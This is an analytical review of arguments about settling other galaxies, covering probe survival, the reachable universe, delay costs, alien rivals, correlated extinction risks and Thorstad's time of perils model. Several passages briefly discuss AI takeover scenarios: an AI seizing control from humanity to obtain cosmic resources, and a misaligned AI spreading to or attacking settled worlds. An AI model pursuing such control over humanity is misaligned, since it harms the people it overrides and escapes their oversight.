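Heavy probes could probably survive collisions with dust. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) sets the upper limit on the impact energy a probe could survive at the energy needed to break all its chemical bonds, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. For a 15-tonne probe, that is about 10^12 joules, a million times the energy of the grenade blast. He concludes that braking is a bigger problem for heavy probes than dust. He also reports evidence that large grains may be more common than the usual models suggest, at least within galaxies.

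Stopping on the way would also help. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe, and Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 50% of light speed gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to regain speed. At 80%, it gets 60% farther. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, stopping puts about six times as many galaxies within reach at 50% of light speed and about four times as many at 80%. A replicator can also build new copies at each stop, so losses don't multiply over the whole journey. With ten times the dust, reaching the farthest galaxies in ten equal legs would take about 31 launches per leg, while a direct trip would take 7 × 10^14 launches at the start. Stopping is more complicated than launching directly, but it makes the project far less sensitive to dust.

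Later research on spacecraft damage mostly concerns slower trips between nearby stars. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) reviews work on craft travelling at 5% to 50% of light speed. In that work, graphite withstood some kinds of bombardment better than quartz, and dust could strip away surface layers unless the craft had a shield or a narrow front. Below about 20% of light speed, a shield adds fairly little mass. According to *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a fast probe on the way to the nearest star, about four light-years away. At that rate, 10,000 light-years of similar space would remove more than a metre. This supports Armstrong and Sandberg's suggestion that the main launches might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way, where space is much emptier. Nobody has tested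 a probe at anything like these speeds.

The collectors would need more careful control than the paper implies. Armstrong and Sandberg regard collisions between them as manageable, since each would have energy to spare for steering. According to *Ground to Dust* (2025), a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself without steering in about the time of one orbit, which is 88 days at Mercury's distance. *Dust to Dust* (2026) describes how fragments from each collision would smash more collectors until only dust remained. A six-hour launch would leave little time for such a chain of collisions, but controllers would have to prevent one throughout construction, and for 11,400 years if the replicators weighed 500 tons.

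A civilisation might not need a swarm. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on extraterrestrial intelligence, describes a proposal by Gould to send craft between galaxies by swinging them past black holes that orbit a much larger one.

### The reachable universe and the cost of delay

The accelerating expansion of space limits how far any probe can go. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light-years, slightly more than the figure Bostrom used. He estimates that it encloses about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe. Armstrong and Sandberg's total of 4.13 billion is lower because they count only bright galaxies and assume their probes slow down along the way.

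Most settlers could never report home. A probe that goes more than halfway to the boundary can't return or get a signal back to Earth, and about seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that point.

Each year, the boundary of the reachable region moves inward by about a light-year relative to the galaxies, and about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total, pass out of reach. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group remain reachable.

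These figures support Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by just one part in five billion. A 1% improvement justifies a delay of about 50 million years, more than Bostrom's "over 10 million". Delay also wastes starlight, but this adds little to the loss if a civilisation can extract energy from matter in other ways. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

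Waiting for faster probes can pay as well. In Sandberg's analysis, a delay of d years gets a probe to its destination sooner if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where L is the distance in light-years and v₁ and v₂ are the old and new speeds as fractions of light speed. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, going from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by 36, which is far more than even a billion years of delay would cost.

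Sandberg finds that when two groups compete from the same starting point, the one with more resources can reach every target first by launching faster probes. The weaker group's best hope is to launch early and secretly, even when both would do better to wait.

The limit depends on dark energy, which drives the acceleration. Ord assumes the density of dark energy stays constant. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit to the number of reachable galaxies. If it grew stronger, expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and a civilisation could not wait as long.

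Bostrom used similar estimates in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers probes at 50% and 99% of light speed. A reading group's summary of one chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, reports that the reachable resources could support at least 10^85 computer operations, equivalent to 10^58 human lives. That is a million times the 10^52 lives in his 2013 paper, mainly because he now assumed much more computing power per star. In the same chapter, Bostrom argues that a single well-coordinated agent, patient and careful about existential risks, could eventually obtain these resources with no more than human intelligence. An AI that took control from humanity could therefore obtain them.

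### What other civilisations would change

If humanity could reach other galaxies, older civilisations could have reached the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg run their calculation backwards and find that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have arrived from 2.6 million galaxies, and probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light from 388 million. They give several reasons why at least some group in almost any civilisation would want to expand, and one group might be enough. According to *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), a single actor could start filling every reachable galaxy with only the resources needed for the first spacecraft.

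Seeing no other civilisations is only weak evidence that none is on its way here. As Ord explains, a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would become visible from Earth only when it had come halfway, and one spreading at nearly light speed only shortly before it arrived. It is harder to explain why none seems to be here already. Perhaps life is far rarer than people suppose, or probes arrived long ago and stay hidden. Perhaps civilisations always destroy themselves before they can spread. Armstrong and Sandberg find that less likely given how many places a civilisation could have started from, since every one would have to fail before its first launch, and they count this lower likelihood as good news for humanity.

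Undiscovered alien civilisations could greatly reduce the number of galaxies humanity could settle. Suppose equally fast civilisations on every side stopped humanity a tenth of the way to the edge of the reachable universe. Humanity would then get about a thousandth of the volume, or 20 million galaxies instead of 20 billion. Delay would lose a larger share of those galaxies, because the other civilisations would keep advancing, but even at close to light speed the loss would be only about one part in a billion per year.

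In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) works out where such borders would form, given each side's speed, starting date and distance. If expansion is fast and astronomers can already see two expanding civilisations, humanity would probably meet a border in every direction. Sandberg concludes that a civilisation that expects rivals should concentrate on targets at roughly the typical distance between civilisations, since targets much closer to home offer little gain and others will probably have taken those much farther away.

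Armstrong and Sandberg end by considering the opposite case, that humanity is alone. They write that its descendants could then spread over vast distances and become enormously numerous in a universe that would otherwise contain nothing of value. Citing "Astronomical Waste", they suggest that people may therefore have a much greater duty to protect this future than they normally recognise.

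## Whether settlement would protect humanity from extinction

Many advocates of space travel see settlement as protection against extinction as well as an opportunity. If people lived in many places, a disaster in one would not kill everybody.

If they are right, Bostrom's choice between speed and safety is less stark, because settling space sooner would also make humanity safer. Suppose humanity runs a 0.1% risk of extinction every year until it settles space, and no risk afterwards. Settling a year sooner would then reduce the total risk by up to a tenth of a percentage point. In "Astronomical Waste", a reduction of one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay, so the safety gained by settling a year sooner would be worth up to a million years of delay. Bostrom did not discuss this possibility in 2003.

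### What these authors wrote about safety in space

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) considers why the next few centuries might be a critical phase, after which civilisation could expect to last a very long time. One possible reason is that self-sustaining colonies would have spread over several planets and solar systems, which would lower the risk of extinction. Other possible reasons are that superintelligent planning would help civilisation avoid dangers, and that people would already have developed most of the dangerous technologies, so any that were going to destroy humanity would have done so. Bostrom introduces these as things "one might believe" and does not say how far he believes them.

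Bostrom gave much the same three reasons in 2013 to explain why a civilisation that reaches technological maturity in good condition would probably keep its prospects. In that setting, colonies protect humanity after it has reached that point, but do nothing to help it survive the dangerous period beforehand.

His institute's practical advice did not include colonies either. An undated page of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests mapping large asteroids, running a bunker with a quarantined population and at least a decade of supplies, and above all doing more research. It lists space settlement only as a danger, because a race to settle space might itself be an existential risk.

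Sandberg had been much more enthusiastic in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction*, a 2008 article he wrote with Matheny and Ćirković for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They pointed out that a species' chances of survival depend closely on the extent of its range, and called settling space sooner rather than later "perhaps the most effective means of reducing the risk of human extinction". But they added that refuges on Earth would probably be cheaper, and they wanted some to be remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied.

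Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković's account of the dangers also weakens the comparison with other species, because a wide range protects a species from local disasters and the worst dangers they describe are not local. They put the chance that any one natural hazard, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill off humanity at less than one in 100 million per year. They were more worried about engineered pathogens, which can reach even isolated people if they also infect many other species.

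Armstrong and Sandberg list survival as one of five reasons a civilisation might spread. Some groups, such as utilitarians, enthusiasts or religious movements, may simply want to settle space. Others, such as criminals or the oppressed, may want to escape. A dominant group may settle everything first to stop such groups, and a whole civilisation may do the same to keep other civilisations out.

A civilisation with only a few stars could die in a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst, so it has reason to spread across its galaxy. It could still destroy itself in a war if it had only one galaxy, which gives it reason to reach others, especially those that the expansion of space will soon carry out of everyone's reach. Armstrong and Sandberg are predicting what civilisations would do to survive, not advising humanity.

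They also suggest that a civilisation could first settle its own solar system, which would make it "far more resilient", and then gradually master risky technologies such as AI and self-copying machines. This order may be possible, but those technologies are what make their own settlement project easy, so a civilisation that delayed them would have to settle its solar system in some harder way.

### Disasters that spread between worlds

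In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord accepts the statistical argument for settlement as a hedge against extinction. If the number of settled worlds keeps growing, and a disaster on one does not make a disaster on another more likely, humanity has a good chance of lasting indefinitely. But many risks are correlated across worlds. War, disease, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values could spread from world to world. A misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with humanity's) or a collapse of the vacuum of space would probably reach every world. Ord concludes that settlement removes the independent risks but cannot replace direct work on the correlated ones.

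Two worlds are safer than one even if their fates are only partly independent. A tyrant who takes over Earth, for example, might well fail to take over Mars. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of destroying each world. The chance of losing both is 1% if the risks are independent, 5% if the loss of one gives the other a 50% chance of being lost too, and 10% only if the two always share the same fate.

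On the other hand, every extra world is another place where a disaster can begin. Suppose that each of ten worlds has a 1% chance per century of starting a catastrophe. If the catastrophe then has a 50% chance of reaching each of the others, the chance of losing all ten is below 0.1% per century, compared with 1% for a single world. But if the worlds are in closer contact and that 50% rises to 90%, the chance of losing all ten is about 4%, and humanity would be safer on one world. The two risks are equal when the chance of spreading to each world is around 75%.

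Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, expects some worlds to be very well isolated. A hostile AI or a harmful ideology can travel as information at the speed of light, but somebody has to receive it. Some settlers will have left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and they may deliberately cut off contact, perhaps with the help of their own AI. Only a minority of worlds would have to succeed in this for humanity to survive.

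A commenter objected that an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth would not need a receiver, because it could send killer probes. Present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and colonies there would be far more fragile than settlements on Earth. Rendall replied that few aggressors would want to hunt down hermits, and that the hermits might see an attack coming. This is plausible for a human tyrant but less plausible for an AI that wants all the matter it can get. As the commenter pointed out, such an AI would have the same reason to take Pluto as to take Earth.

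### Whether settled worlds would fight

Bostrom's worry about settlement races comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in a 1998 paper that a species spreading from star to star would tend to evolve culturally towards rapid expansion. Colonies that put everything into the next launch reach new stars first and found more colonies, so their habits become more common with each generation. The settlers may use up resources just to stay ahead of each other.

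Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this model depends on short hops. If a civilisation launches probes directly at distant targets, at most two steps separate the original culture from any of its colonies, which leaves little opportunity for such drift.

But their reply doesn't address rivalry at the start, and their own reasoning about motives makes that rivalry look serious. A civilisation might be happy to leave the universe empty, yet fear that others will take it and use its resources against them. Each knows the others reason the same way, and launching takes very few resources. So, they write, "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first". Rival factions within one solar system could reason this way too, and each might then have a motive to attack before the other could launch.

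A single dominant group could prevent such a race by filling the universe with what Armstrong and Sandberg call police probes. These would keep the peace, but they would also make the universe's worlds less independent, because a flaw in the probes' instructions would affect every galaxy at once.

The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that settlement would produce catastrophic wars. People on distant worlds would evolve into many species, with their own cultures, politics and religions. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people need a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace, and no sovereign could police worlds so far apart, so each would fear the others when it was not fighting them. In a passage quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concluded that every second of delay is "immensely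 desirable", the opposite of the case for speed that Bostrom had considered. Torres also wrote, in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), that the probability of annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall" in a settled universe.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, answered that attacking another solar system would hardly ever be worthwhile. The defenders would have far better supplies and information, and they could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. He also dismissed Torres's suggestion that settlers might build weapons able to destroy galaxies. Tearing apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules and at least tens of millions of years. Releasing that much energy would require converting the entire mass of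 more than 3,000 Suns.

These are good reasons to doubt that settlers would fight for plunder, but in Torres's argument they would fight mainly out of fear. An attacker who wants to remove a threat doesn't care whether the defenders destroy their own resources, and doesn't need to destroy a galaxy. If one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes failed to brake, it would hit a planet with the energy of more than 200,000 megatons of TNT, and their launcher could send 1.5 billion such probes in six hours.

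Ćirković also argues that aggression comes from natural selection, and that descendants who design their own minds would leave it behind. This is hard to reconcile with another argument in the same paper. He expects agents that want to build spaceships to outlast and outnumber agents that want to make paperclips, because the spaceship builders would win any conflict. If selection still works that way, it could also favour aggressive settlers.

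He is more convincing when he separates settlement by distance. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, delays comparable to those that ancient empires coped with. The delays reach millennia only across a whole galaxy or beyond. Torres's argument is therefore weakest against a colony on Mars. But such a colony would also offer the least protection against extinction, since a hostile AI could cross the same short distance. Worlds farther apart would be safer from each other's disasters, but it would be harder for anyone to keep the peace between them.

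Ćirković adds that people will become more diverse on Earth too, where their enemies are much closer, and that only repression could prevent this diversification. He argues that if humanity stayed on Earth, other intelligent species might take the rest of the universe. If Torres were right about war, humanity would then be an easy target for them.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks even the solar system is small enough for its settlements to endanger each other. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Lasers and other energy beams might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross Earth, though they would take longer to cross the outer part. A reviewer in *Boston Review* credits Deudney with exposing how little the advocates of expansion think about its consequences. Rendall is less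 worried, arguing that worlds that seldom deal with each other, like Bolivia and Bhutan, would have little to fight about.

### Why the prize may depend on the hedge

Bostrom's estimates of a billion years or more assume that humanity lasts that long. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out what follows if the danger never passes. In the simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same probability, r, of dying out in each. The expected value of the future is then

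v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. For the expected future to last a billion years, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century.

In this model, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, however high the risk was. Even eliminating it is worth only the value of one century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next. So preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the risk will later fall and stay low. Thorstad calls the claim that this will happen the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

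To see how far and how soon the risk must fall, Thorstad assumes that it stays at 20% per century for a while and then drops to a lower level for good. The value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life at today's value, is:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
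|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Settlement is one proposed reason why the risk of extinction would fall. Sagan thought every civilisation would have to travel into space to survive, and Ćirković and Elon Musk have made similar arguments. But settlement would have to come soon and remove nearly all the risk, and Thorstad doubts that it would do both.

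Thorstad cites Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century: one in 10,000 from natural causes, one in 1,000 from climate change, and one in six overall. In the simple model, a settlement that removed all the natural and climate risk at once would lengthen the expected future by four years, from 5 centuries to about 5.04. Much of the remaining risk comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine an AI that could take control of Earth but not of a small colony on Mars.

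Colonies many light-years apart would have more time to prepare, but Thorstad expects establishing them to take many millennia. The probes Armstrong and Sandberg describe would be quicker once they existed, covering 50 light-years in a century at half the speed of light. But on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the technology could take a few thousand years to arrive. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

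Natural disasters do matter over much longer periods. Ćirković uses the traditional figure of a one in 100 million chance per year of an asteroid impact that kills everyone. At that rate, a humanity confined to Earth and without defences would last 100 million years on average and have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate. Settlement would be excellent protection against this danger, but it would not be urgent.

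Rendall replies to Thorstad that humanity might survive until it had settled several worlds, and that a few isolated worlds could then be enough for it to survive almost anything. Advanced AI might also end the perilous period by managing the other risks. Thorstad deliberately sets aside this possibility, which is close to the first reason Bostrom gave in 2009.

Even a small chance that the risk will fall later can make reducing it now very valuable. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it will drop to one in ten million per century after two perilous centuries. By Thorstad's formula, that possibility alone makes a 10% reduction in this century's risk worth about 160 centuries. Thorstad's doubts would have to push the probability far below one in 1,000 to remove the astronomical value.

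Counting simulated minds also makes the value of settlement depend less on lasting safety. Thorstad considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last, but even if value grows with the square of time, a 10% reduction in risk is worth only 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20%. Bostrom's computers would increase value far more abruptly. The computers around a single star could run 10^25 minds at once, so in one century they would support a billion times as many lives as Earth would in a billion years. Humanity would only have to survive until it had built them. Even if it died out a century later, its future would have been enormous, though it would have lost nearly everything in Bostrom's largest estimate.

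By Bostrom's figures, an average star could support only about as many biological people as live on Earth now. For a vast number of them to live, humanity would have to settle a great many stars or survive for a very long time, and it would have to stay safe while it spread.
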